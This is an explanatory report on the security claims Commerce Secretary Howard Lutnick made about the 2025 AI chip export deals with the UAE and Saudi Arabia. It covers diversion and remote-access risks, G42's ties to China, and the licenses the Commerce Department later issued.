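# Howard Lutnick's Security Claims for the 2025 UAE and Saudi AI Chip Deals

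## What was agreed in May 2025, and what did Lutnick say would protect the chips?

In May 2025 President Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). His administration used the trip to back larger sales of American artificial intelligence (AI) chips to the Gulf than Washington had allowed before. The chips, most of them from Nvidia, do the calculations that train and run AI models. The US government restricts their sale abroad largely to keep them from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces those restrictions, told the public, and three weeks later the Senate, that American companies would stay in charge of the exported chips.

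### Export licenses and the AI diffusion rule

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer abroad, often with conditions. Congress put the current system into law in 2018, and the president runs it mainly through the Commerce Department, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items, sets the license requirements and investigates violations. A chip may need another license when its first buyer passes it on, whether to another country or to someone else in the same country.

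Washington has restricted advanced chip sales to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the rules to countries including the UAE because officials feared that China could get the chips through intermediaries, as Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Passing controlled chips to a buyer, country or use that the US government has not authorized is called diversion. A Chinese company can also use chips without smuggling them, by renting time on chips in an Emirati data center, for example, and using them over a network. BIS gave this remote access as its reason for a new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A buyer's promise never to resell chips addresses only diversion. Remote access depends on who runs the data center and who decides which customers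 may use it.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier had unlimited access, and the bottom tier, which included China and Russia, had none. The Gulf states were in the middle tier, with limited access, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block described one aim of the rule as keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

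Companies had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce it. GAO found in May 2026 that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind or replace the rule, so it was still legally in effect. BIS formally removed most of it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

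Dropping the rule lifted the caps on the Gulf states, but in practice the chips still needed a license. The Commerce Department had to approve chips for buyers in both countries in November 2025, as it announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. So Lutnick's department would decide what could ship and on what terms, whatever the two governments said in May 2025.

### What the governments signed, what companies ordered and what the press reported

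The UAE agreement, which the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, came on May 15 in Abu Dhabi. The fullest official summary of its terms is a few lines in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. The summary doesn't include a number of chips. Reuters, in the report that KSL carried, noted that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned greater access to chips.

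On the same day, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. The campus is planned to cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. Its builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Under the Biden administration, G42 had agreed to drop the Chinese company Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, but Hawkins and colleagues wrote that some Pentagon officials doubted it would cut its Chinese ties entirely. Two weeks after the unveiling, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba (2025), named the first project under the U.S.-UAE partnership in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration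 Partnership*. The project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center from G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026.

The best-known figure, 500,000 of the most advanced Nvidia chips a year, comes from unnamed sources who described a draft. On May 13, Hawkins and colleagues reported for Bloomberg that the allowance would run to 2027. Two days later, Reuters reported that it would run at least through 2027 and possibly to 2030 (carried by Malay Mail, 2025). Both reported that one-fifth, or 100,000 chips a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. Reuters gave Microsoft and Oracle as examples. Both outlets warned that the terms could change, and neither government confirmed the figures at the time.

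The draft allowance was very large. Bloomberg's sources said G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. They said this was about four times what the diffusion rule would have let the company buy, which implies a limit of roughly 250,000 to 375,000 H100s under that rule. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Rand Corporation, estimated that the full 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's newer B200 chips (The National, 2025). By that estimate, the finished campus could hold up to five years' worth of chips under the reported allowance, and its first gigawatt could hold up to one year's worth.

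Saudi Arabia's chips came through company deals. On May 13 in Riyadh, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced that Humain, a new state-backed Saudi AI company, would receive 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These were GB300s, and Nvidia was to supply several hundred thousand more processors over five years, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. The chip designer AMD signed a $10 billion collaboration with Humain for 500 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's summary of the Saudi visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), lists investments in data centers and technology but does not mention Humain, Nvidia or any safeguards for chips.

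### Lutnick's statement of May 15

Lutnick first described the safeguards in the Commerce Department's press release about the campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). He said that "American companies will operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services" in the region, and that the agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology."

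The rest of the release is less strict about who will operate the campus. G42 is to build it, and it will then be "operated in partnership with several US companies." A data center's owner, the operator that runs it day to day, and the customers who use its computing power (its "compute") can be three different companies. Lutnick's sentence rules out G42 as an operator, but the wording in the rest of the release allows it. The two are consistent if G42 will only own the buildings while American companies run them, but the release doesn't include that explanation.

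The release also describes the customers, with the compute "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers." Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The release doesn't specify the nationality of the other providers, so an Emirati company could qualify if approved, and it doesn't identify who gives the approval. This matters more if the press reports that G42 would get a fifth of the chips were right, because Lutnick's promise of American operators would have to cover those chips too.

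The guarantees in the release are "stringent measures" against diversion, and joint work on know-your-customer checks, which cloud companies use to establish who their clients are. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also wrote of "rigorous security guarantees," but the passage quoted in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) gives no more detail. One of Reuters' sources on the draft said that a working group, still to be set up, would later settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip, which may explain the vagueness. If the signed version kept this arrangement, the two governments had yet to write much of the substance of the guarantees when Lutnick called them strong.

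The UAE Embassy published the Emirati version, *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the same day. It includes Lutnick's sentence about American operators but omits both the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and his sentence about security guarantees. It may be an earlier draft or an edit for length, although Lutnick also opens by hailing "the announcement of the campus" rather than "today's agreement," as in the American version.

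Al Otaiba was more specific on May 28, describing a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved UAE organizations that acquire American technology follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. These are recognizable controls and a stronger answer than the press release gave. But his description implies that Emirati organizations will hold some of the chips themselves. The ambassador treated the "direct involvement" of American companies as a further protection, which is weaker than having American companies operate everything.

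### The Senate hearing of June 4

Lutnick said more at a budget hearing before a Senate Appropriations subcommittee on June 4, 2025. Senate Democrats had already written to him urging the administration to reconsider the Gulf deals. The exchanges below follow Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*.

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, began with China's output of advanced chips, which Lutnick put at probably close to 200,000 a year. The reported UAE allowance is two and a half times that. Coons said the diffusion rule had required more than half of AI compute to be in America, and that the administration had set it aside without a clear replacement. He worried that the UAE deal would make the United States depend on computing power in the Middle East.

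Lutnick agreed with the target, saying "more than 50% of compute must be on our shores." He did not say whether he meant the world's compute or only compute that runs on American chips. He also said the UAE deal requires a buyer of a significant number of chips to invest in American data centers "for an equal amount of chips."

The two promises are related, but keeping one does not guarantee the other. If America starts with more than half, equal additions on both sides reduce its share but never take it below half. For example, if America has 60 units out of 100 and each side adds 20, America then has 80 out of 140, or 57 percent. This works only if the Emirati money pays for data centers that would not otherwise have been built, and the White House's wording does not ensure that, because it counts financing as much as building. A matching rule for the UAE also does not limit construction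 in other countries.

Lutnick then said the administration would let allies in general buy AI chips, provided that an approved American operator runs the data center and the cloud connected to it also belongs to one. "So we control it while it's over there," he said. Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025) reported the same condition and took it as a sign of the guidance that would follow the diffusion rule. Lutnick was describing the administration's plan, and no regulation yet contained the condition.

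Lutnick's reasoning is that an American company must follow American law wherever its machines are, and that an operator controlling the building and the customer accounts can see if chips are removed and refuse Chinese clients. He went further than the May 15 release by saying that the operator and the cloud company must both be American and approved. How much control this gives depends on who grants the approval and what an operator must check, and Lutnick did not explain either.

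About half an hour later, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked him to send Congress the text of the UAE agreement, with any side letters and security annexes, before the department issued licenses. Lutnick offered to go over it with him in private and left publication to the State Department. He said the agreement was "not a legally-binding commitment" but a framework for pursuing things. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, "That's required." A non-binding framework cannot require the UAE to build anything in America or keep G42 from operating a data center, but an export license can, because the department may write conditions into it and punish a company that breaks them.

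### The claims, numbered

Lutnick's statement and testimony come down to six claims. The first four concern the UAE.

1. American companies will operate the data centers in the UAE.
2. American companies will manage the cloud services that those data centers offer in the region.
3. The agreement with the UAE contains strong security guarantees against diversion.
4. The UAE must pay for data centers in America with an equal amount of chips.
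5. Any ally may buy AI chips if an approved American operator runs the data center and an approved American operator runs the cloud, so that the United States keeps control. This covers all allies.
6. More than half of compute must stay in the United States. This is a limit on the total, whichever country is buying.

Lutnick made no specific claim about Saudi Arabia. The UAE was the only Gulf buyer he discussed in the May 15 release and in his Senate testimony on AI chips, and he appears to have made no other public statement about Saudi safeguards in those weeks. Claim 5 would apply to Humain if the administration counts Saudi Arabia as an ally for this purpose, but Lutnick did not say that it does. But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in Riyadh on May 13 that the spread of American chips was "not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all," according to a Reuters report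 carried by 102.7 WBOW. The detailed Saudi assurances came months later, from the buyer. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that his company had given American officials guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei.

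## Could those safeguards keep the chips' computing power from China?

The safeguards Lutnick described have to work against three risks: chip smuggling, rental by Chinese users, and theft of models or technology. An American company running a data center in Abu Dhabi would probably notice missing chips. It would find it harder to tell who was behind a customer's account, and ordinary commercial security might not stop a spy agency from copying an AI model. In 2025 the White House's David Sacks talked mostly about smuggling, while some of his critics worried more about rental.

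### Chips shipped on to China

Sacks argued that AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle unnoticed. "These are server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons," he told an Amazon conference in June 2025, as Alper (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. In May he had said that an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks." ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* quotes and criticizes that remark.

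A rack is a cabinet full of servers, and the chips inside can be removed. ChinaTalk objects that someone could swap them for dummies, which a count of racks would miss. The Justice Department alleges something similar in a smuggling case. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers to fool the manufacturer's compliance team and diverted at least $510 million worth of real servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

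Those replicas were in storage, however. In a working data center, a replica would do no calculations, so the company running the machines would see its capacity fall. An American operator's main advantage over a visiting auditor is that its software sends work to the chips all day, which continuously checks that they are still there. The operator can also control who enters the server halls and report a loss to BIS. It can't do any of this for chips in transit, or for chips that G42 runs itself.

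Washington depends on inspections for those chips, and it has few inspectors. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, said in a 2022 interview cited by ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department had two people doing site visits in all of China. In a document from Senator Cotton's office, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler says the smuggling his agency catches is perhaps "just the tip of the iceberg." One remedy is to have the chips report their own location. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) proposes writing such trackers into the rules of the UAE partnership.

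### Chinese customers who rent the chips

Remote access doesn't move the chips, so an inventory can't detect it. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way, on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance has since arranged to use a large cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company, Aolani, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026).

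The usual safeguard is a know-your-customer check. The operator asks who owns the customer and who is paying, then compares the names with the US government's lists of restricted parties. This will catch Alibaba if it applies under its own name, but is less likely to catch a new company in a third country that plans to pass its computing time to a Chinese developer.

Once a customer has access, the operator can see how many chips it uses and for how long, and can close the account, but it is harder to see what the chips are being used for. American companies have "limited visibility into how their customers use their chips," according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Encryption can reduce that visibility further. A G42 subsidiary sells a version of Microsoft's cloud on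 which foreign governments can obtain customers' data but can't read it, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Emirati hospitals have good reasons to want that protection, but it would also make a suspicious customer's work harder for American investigators to examine.

Washington can more easily enforce a ban on Chinese customers when the operator is American, but it has to impose the ban first. Where no law or license forbids Chinese customers, an American cloud company may accept them as readily as an Emirati company would. Some months before the remote-access rule of November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment found that BIS could have barred Chinese users through conditions on chip exports but historically had not done so.

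### Theft of models and technology

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips, without access to the original hardware or a customer account. An operator can restrict which employees have access to the weights, vet those employees, encrypt the files and monitor for large data transfers out of the building.

CSIS analysts toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. The security seemed to them to match normal American commercial practice, although they could not fully verify G42's claims. They questioned whether commercial practice is enough, because it typically addresses privacy and cybercrime, and a state can mount a much more serious attack. They cited a RAND analysis that found that AI companies and cloud providers, in the United States as well as the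 UAE, fall well short of the security needed to protect model weights.

So the weakness exists outside Abu Dhabi too. In the Gulf, though, the host government has its own intelligence services and close ties to Beijing. An American operator can fire a dishonest employee, but it has little defense if the state that controls the land and the power supply demands entry.

### A G42 building, an American operator and a foreign tenant

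Suppose a software company from a third country wants to rent several thousand chips in a building that G42 owns and an American cloud company runs. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the nearest real case, Microsoft's arrangement with G42. G42 owns and runs the building, and Microsoft runs the cloud in an enclave inside it that G42 does not operate. The conditions of the US export license apply in that enclave.

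If the tenant signs up with Microsoft, Microsoft should check it. If it buys a service that G42 sells on top of Microsoft's cloud, G42 should check it first, having agreed to screen out Chinese entities. Microsoft operates the chips, which are on G42's premises, so it can cut the tenant off in either case. A binding agreement between the two companies supports these safeguards with financial penalties, arbitration in London, and a compliance committee that is meant to meet every quarter.

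If G42 runs the site itself, it holds the chips, leases out the capacity, vets the tenants and keeps the usage records. The US government then relies on what G42 reports or an auditor finds. The agreement with Microsoft appears not to cover such sites. The government can still punish a breach by revoking a license, but Chavez points out that this comes after the damage and hurts the United States too. G42 might check its tenants just as carefully. One of its executives complained to CSIS that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors, which suggests that the controls were real and that G42 would gain by loosening them.

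Periodic audits have another weakness, which Chavez calls drift. A site starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra power and another building. Each change looks minor, and no official reviews the much larger site that results.

The four main Gulf projects divided these jobs very differently when Chavez compared them in October 2025:

| Project | Who runs the AI systems | Who runs the building | Security agreement besides export licenses |
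|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft | G42 | Binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | American companies (expected) | The UAE, through G42 | US-UAE partnership, with details unsettled |
| Amazon and Humain | Amazon | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
| Nvidia and Humain | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

Humain was to run its Nvidia chips with no American operator. The administration insisted that the UAE agreement had safeguards but did not respond to questions about the Saudi deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*.

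### Objections about China in 2025, and the replies

Eight Senate Democrats (2025) wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on May 19 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both partnered with Huawei, held joint exercises with China's military and built relationships with Chinese military universities. Because of these ties, the senators feared that China's military could get access to Saudi and Emirati data centers and train models there for use against American troops. Sacks's point about two-ton racks does not address this risk, because it does not depend on smuggling chips.

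Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague at the White House, came closer to answering this question in an interview the same day, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration partnership* (2025). He described physical checks on every chip and controls to keep users from "countries of concern" off the hardware. He also said American companies would run the vast majority of the chips. The summary doesn't explain how the controls would work or who would test them.

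Sacks also argued more broadly that refusing to sell would push the Gulf states "into the arms of China." ChinaTalk answered that China was too short of AI chips to supply them, since any chip it sent to the Gulf would be one fewer at home. In March 2026, Sacks still called the diversion fears "bogus" and doubted that Iran would be bombing Emirati data centers if they served China, The National (2026) reported. But Iran's choice of targets is weak evidence about who rents computing time in those data centers.

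John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), took a friendlier line in his letter to Lutnick of June 27. He praised the UAE deal and then listed the terms he wanted:

- No country without a US defense treaty should host more than 10 percent of the world's compute for training frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones.
- No American hyperscaler should keep more than 49 percent of its advanced compute overseas.
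- Agreements should limit total computing power instead of the number of chips.
- Data centers with American technology should contain no Chinese chips or equipment, and Chinese entities and nationals should have no access to them, in person or remotely.
- Advanced chips should report which city or state they are in.

The case for limiting computing power rather than the number of chips is that a fixed number of chips provides more computing power as new, faster models are released. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that one of Nvidia's GB200 chips is equivalent to about 2.5 of the older H100s. If the UAE used an allowance of 500,000 chips a year to buy only GB200s, it would get the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s.

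Moolenaar also wanted all frontier models to be trained in the United States and their weights to stay under American physical and legal control. Because a model's weights must be loaded onto chips before it can serve anyone, the weight requirement would keep the best American models off the Abu Dhabi campus, unless an American-run data hall there counts as American control. The UAE's "Regulated Technology Environment," with its audits and outside validation, addresses his concerns about access and security, but the public terms of the deal don't address his ceilings.

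The day after the campus announcement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed judging any Gulf deal by the number of chips, who gets them, the security measures, and what the other side concedes. They thought the risk was manageable for tens of thousands of chips over two or three years, and Humain's first 18,000 would fall within that limit. Chips equivalent to more than about 400,000 H100s in two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track for frontier-scale data centers. The share reported for G42, over a million by 2027, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

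They were less strict than Moolenaar on remote access. They would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military and intelligence work, but let them buy ordinary cloud services, partly to keep them dependent on foreign suppliers. This distinction is reasonable, but it requires the operator to judge what customers are doing as well as who they are.

They thought Washington's best means of enforcement was the threat to withhold future licenses, since AI chips need replacing after three to five years. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a July 2026 rule lets approved Emirati recipients get AI chips without a license. For those recipients, the threat would now have to take another form.

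Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* accepted the security risks but argued that debate about them was obscuring an opportunity. Because only the United States could supply advanced chips in bulk, it could ask for more in return. The article suggested limiting Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies and replacing Chinese cloud services in government systems, such as the Tencent cloud that ran TAMM, the Abu Dhabi government's services platform. *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025), published a month before the deals, had called for at least regular reporting, thorough vetting of staff, checks on customers, and enough money for BIS to enforce these measures. These assessments come from a small group of people, and Adamson and Winter-Levy both co-wrote the CSIS paper with two others.

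### G42's Chinese ties and its security program

In January 2024, the House committee, then chaired by Mike Gallagher, asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. Gallagher alleged that the company had active relationships with blacklisted entities, including Huawei. G42 categorically denied the committee's claims of links to China's government and military industry, according to Space War. It said its advanced technology policy since 2022 had been to align fully with American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies, EnterpriseAM reported.

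G42 acted on the complaints. Its representatives told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies in November 2023 and had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. One representative conceded that much of the equipment had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. Their account is better evidence than G42's own, though Microsoft was an investor in G42. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the CSIS delegation but had no say in the paper.

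The sale of the investments is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also oversees G42. The CSIS paper says this looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment, and Moolenaar asked in his letter for limits on Lunate by name. The telecom company e&, which owned 40 percent of Khazna as of 2021, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that mentions data centers.

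A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had information from 2022 suggesting that G42 gave Huawei technology that later improved Chinese air-to-air missiles. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, noted that the report was unconfirmed but urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers. Even if the report is true, it would not settle how G42 behaves now, because the company says it changed course in 2022.

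G42 says that its Regulated Technology Environment screens staff, restricts access to the chips, logs activity continuously and keeps the regulated systems separate from others. It says it plans two stronger measures: verifying where each chip is, and using cryptography to track how customers use the computing power. The State Department called the environment "already operational" in April 2026 but said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" a shared monitoring picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

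An outsider can check some of this. Lunate advertises a fund that holds Alibaba shares, visitors have seen a data center, and the State Department has put its judgment on record. But the claims that matter most for remote access are about tenants and what they run. Testing those would require customer records and full audit reports, and even Microsoft's agreement with G42 was still unpublished when Chavez wrote.

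### The separate objection that computing power will move abroad

Some critics would have opposed the deals even if no Chinese company could gain access to the chips. The Senate Democrats wrote that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out until the end of 2025, so the Gulf's orders would push American startups further back in line. Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America’s tech future?* (2025), a republished New York Times article, reports that nine current and former officials expressed concerns, including that the world's biggest data centers could be in the Middle East by the end of the decade. Biden officials had rejected a similar 5-gigawatt plan in 2024, partly because they feared it would send AI jobs overseas.

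Lutnick's promise that the UAE would pay for an equal amount of chips in America answers only this objection, because building data centers in America does nothing to check the tenants of data centers in Abu Dhabi.

How well the promise of matching investment answers this objection depends on its terms. In the summary of his interview, Krishnan says that every megawatt built in the UAE will bring a new megawatt in the United States, paid for with new money. The New York Times' sources described a narrower commitment, in which each data center built in the Middle East for an American company would bring "financial support" for one in the United States. That wording leaves out data centers that G42 builds for itself. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also warned that headline investment figures often include projects already underway. Even new money would not produce more chips while Nvidia is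 selling all it can make, because the chips for both sites come from the same supply.

Defenders of the deals replied that America lacks the electricity. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described American data center grids as hitting their physical limits. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the data center company Vultr, told the New York Times that the most power available at an American site that year was about 50 megawatts, enough for 25,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. He said Gulf states could quickly build sites for 100,000 or more. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to Rand, called going abroad "taking the easy way out" and wanted faster permits and a better grid at home instead.

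The electricity argument is hard to reconcile with the promise of matching investment. If America can't power more data centers, the matching ones will have to wait for electricity and the Emirati sites will open first, but if it has enough power, there is less reason to build in Abu Dhabi. The argument and the promise could both hold over a longer period, as new power plants let American construction catch up, but then the timing of the matching investment matters as much as its size.

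## Which chips did the Commerce Department license, and did the licenses match the claims?

The Commerce Department first approved chips for American companies in September and October 2025, which fit Lutnick's promise that American companies would run the data centers. In November it let G42 and Humain buy chips too, and its announcement did not mention an American operator. The licenses are not public, so most of what outsiders know about their conditions comes from short official statements and unnamed sources.

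### The months without approvals

By July 2025 some Trump administration officials were holding up the UAE deal because they feared China could obtain the chips, and the deal might stay on hold unless the UAE accepted new terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by the financial news site investingLive. In early October the Journal gave a second reason for the delay, according to a summary by TipRanks. Lutnick had supported the deal at first, but now wanted the Emiratis to finalize their American investments before his department authorized the chips. The delay frustrated Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks.

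Other outlets, including Tom's Hardware, repeated the claim about Lutnick but relied on the same Journal report. About a week later, Bloomberg provided better support in an article that NDTV carried as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). A US official told Bloomberg that the first licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal amount of investment. Bloomberg's sources added that the timing of later permits would depend partly on those plans. The department's spokesperson said only that it was "fully committed" to the partnership.

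Lutnick probably held back approvals to get investment. The UAE agreement was not legally binding, so withholding licenses gave him a way to insist on the investment. It is unclear how much of the delay this explains. Security worries also played a part, and Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), suggested that the administration might simply have had "bandwidth issues."

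### Licenses for Microsoft, Oracle and other American companies

Microsoft says it was the first company to get chip licenses for the UAE from the Trump administration. The approval came in September, according to Microsoft (2025), and covered the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which the company would ship as GB300s. It had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under Biden-era licenses, so the new licenses would nearly quadruple its computing power there. Brad Smith, the company's president, said it had been close to running out of capacity, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

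Microsoft described the conditions only as "updated and stringent technology safeguards." Smith said they covered cybersecurity and physical security. The chips were for Microsoft's own cloud.

Bloomberg reported in October that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating facilities in the UAE. It named Oracle but not the other buyers, and did not say how many chips were licensed. G42 and other local customers received no licenses. Bloomberg called these the first permits for Nvidia AI chips in the UAE since Trump took office, so Microsoft's September licenses were probably part of the same group.

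Up to this point the licenses matched what Lutnick had told the Senate. But G42 wanted to do more than house chips for other companies. After its deal with Microsoft, it had pressed American officials to let it operate chips directly, according to *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*, a New York Times article reposted by Visit in Rajasthan. In October 2025 a G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives had traveled to Washington repeatedly that year to meet Lutnick and other officials.

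### The November authorization for G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, while Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. A CNBC report, reposted by Newsio as *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025), called this a major reversal because Washington had balked at selling directly to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf. Semafor had reported that G42 got some licenses for Nvidia chips under Biden, so the size of the sale may have been more novel than the fact that it was direct.

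The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," with BIS monitoring compliance. The department did not list the requirements but said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still under discussion when it announced the approvals.

Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that the wider agreements with both countries include terms against diversion to foreign adversaries, but the sources would not describe the conditions on these approvals. G42 (2025) said in a press release that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The department's own statement doesn't mention that framework.

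The most specific public detail about the export licenses is that they limited China's ability to use Emirati data centers remotely, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If so, BIS required more of these buyers than the Carnegie Endowment found it had in the past. How strict the limits were and how BIS checked them are not public.

| Approval | Buyer | Amount | Publicly known conditions | Who would run the chips |
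|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, as GB300s | Cybersecurity and physical security; details not public | Microsoft |
| Reported October 2025 | Oracle and other American companies | Several billion dollars' worth | Followed Emirati investment plans; security terms not public | American companies |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements; BIS monitoring | Not stated |
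| November 19, 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements; BIS monitoring | Not stated |

### Did G42 and Humain need an American operator?

Lutnick's June 2025 condition allowed foreign companies to own AI chips as long as an approved American operator ran them. The November statement confirms that G42 and Humain could buy chips. It does not mention an operator, though the licenses could still require one.

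There are signs that G42 would run at least some of the chips. Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, told a House committee in February 2026 about clusters "used and owned by G42." Helberg was praising a planned monitoring system that would let American policymakers see whether anyone was misusing those clusters. Washington would have less need for such a system if an American company already controlled the machines and the customer accounts. But G42 could own and use the clusters without operating them, and it had also said that the chips would help projects such as Stargate UAE, where American companies were expected to run the AI systems.

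The evidence is a little stronger for Humain, because the plan in 2025 was for the company to run its Nvidia chips itself. No public document shows whether the November approval changed this, so it remains unclear whether either company could legally run its new chips without an American operator.

Sacks, like Krishnan, had promised less than Lutnick, saying only that American companies would run the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. The approval for G42 is consistent with that promise if American companies receive enough of the remaining chips.

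### How large were the approvals?

G42's 35,000 chips are 7 percent of the 500,000 a year reported for the whole UAE and 35 percent of the 100,000 a year reported as G42's own share. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or half of the first 200 megawatts planned for Stargate UAE. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI has more than 200,000 Nvidia chips at its Memphis site, according to Ynet's *Trump approves sale of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and UAE*.

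The percentages are right only if both figures count chips the same way, which is uncertain. Nvidia sells GPUs, the processors that do most of the AI work, in larger units with similar names. Its documentation for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, describes a "superchip" made of two GPUs and one ordinary processor. Lockwood describes a GB300 board with four GPUs, and Nvidia's specifications list 72 GPUs in a full GB300 rack. Ynet and a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report by investingLive (2025) use another term, putting the approval at 35,000 GB300 "servers."

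| If one "GB300" means | GPUs for each company |
|---|---|
| One GPU | 35,000 |
| A two-GPU superchip | 70,000 |
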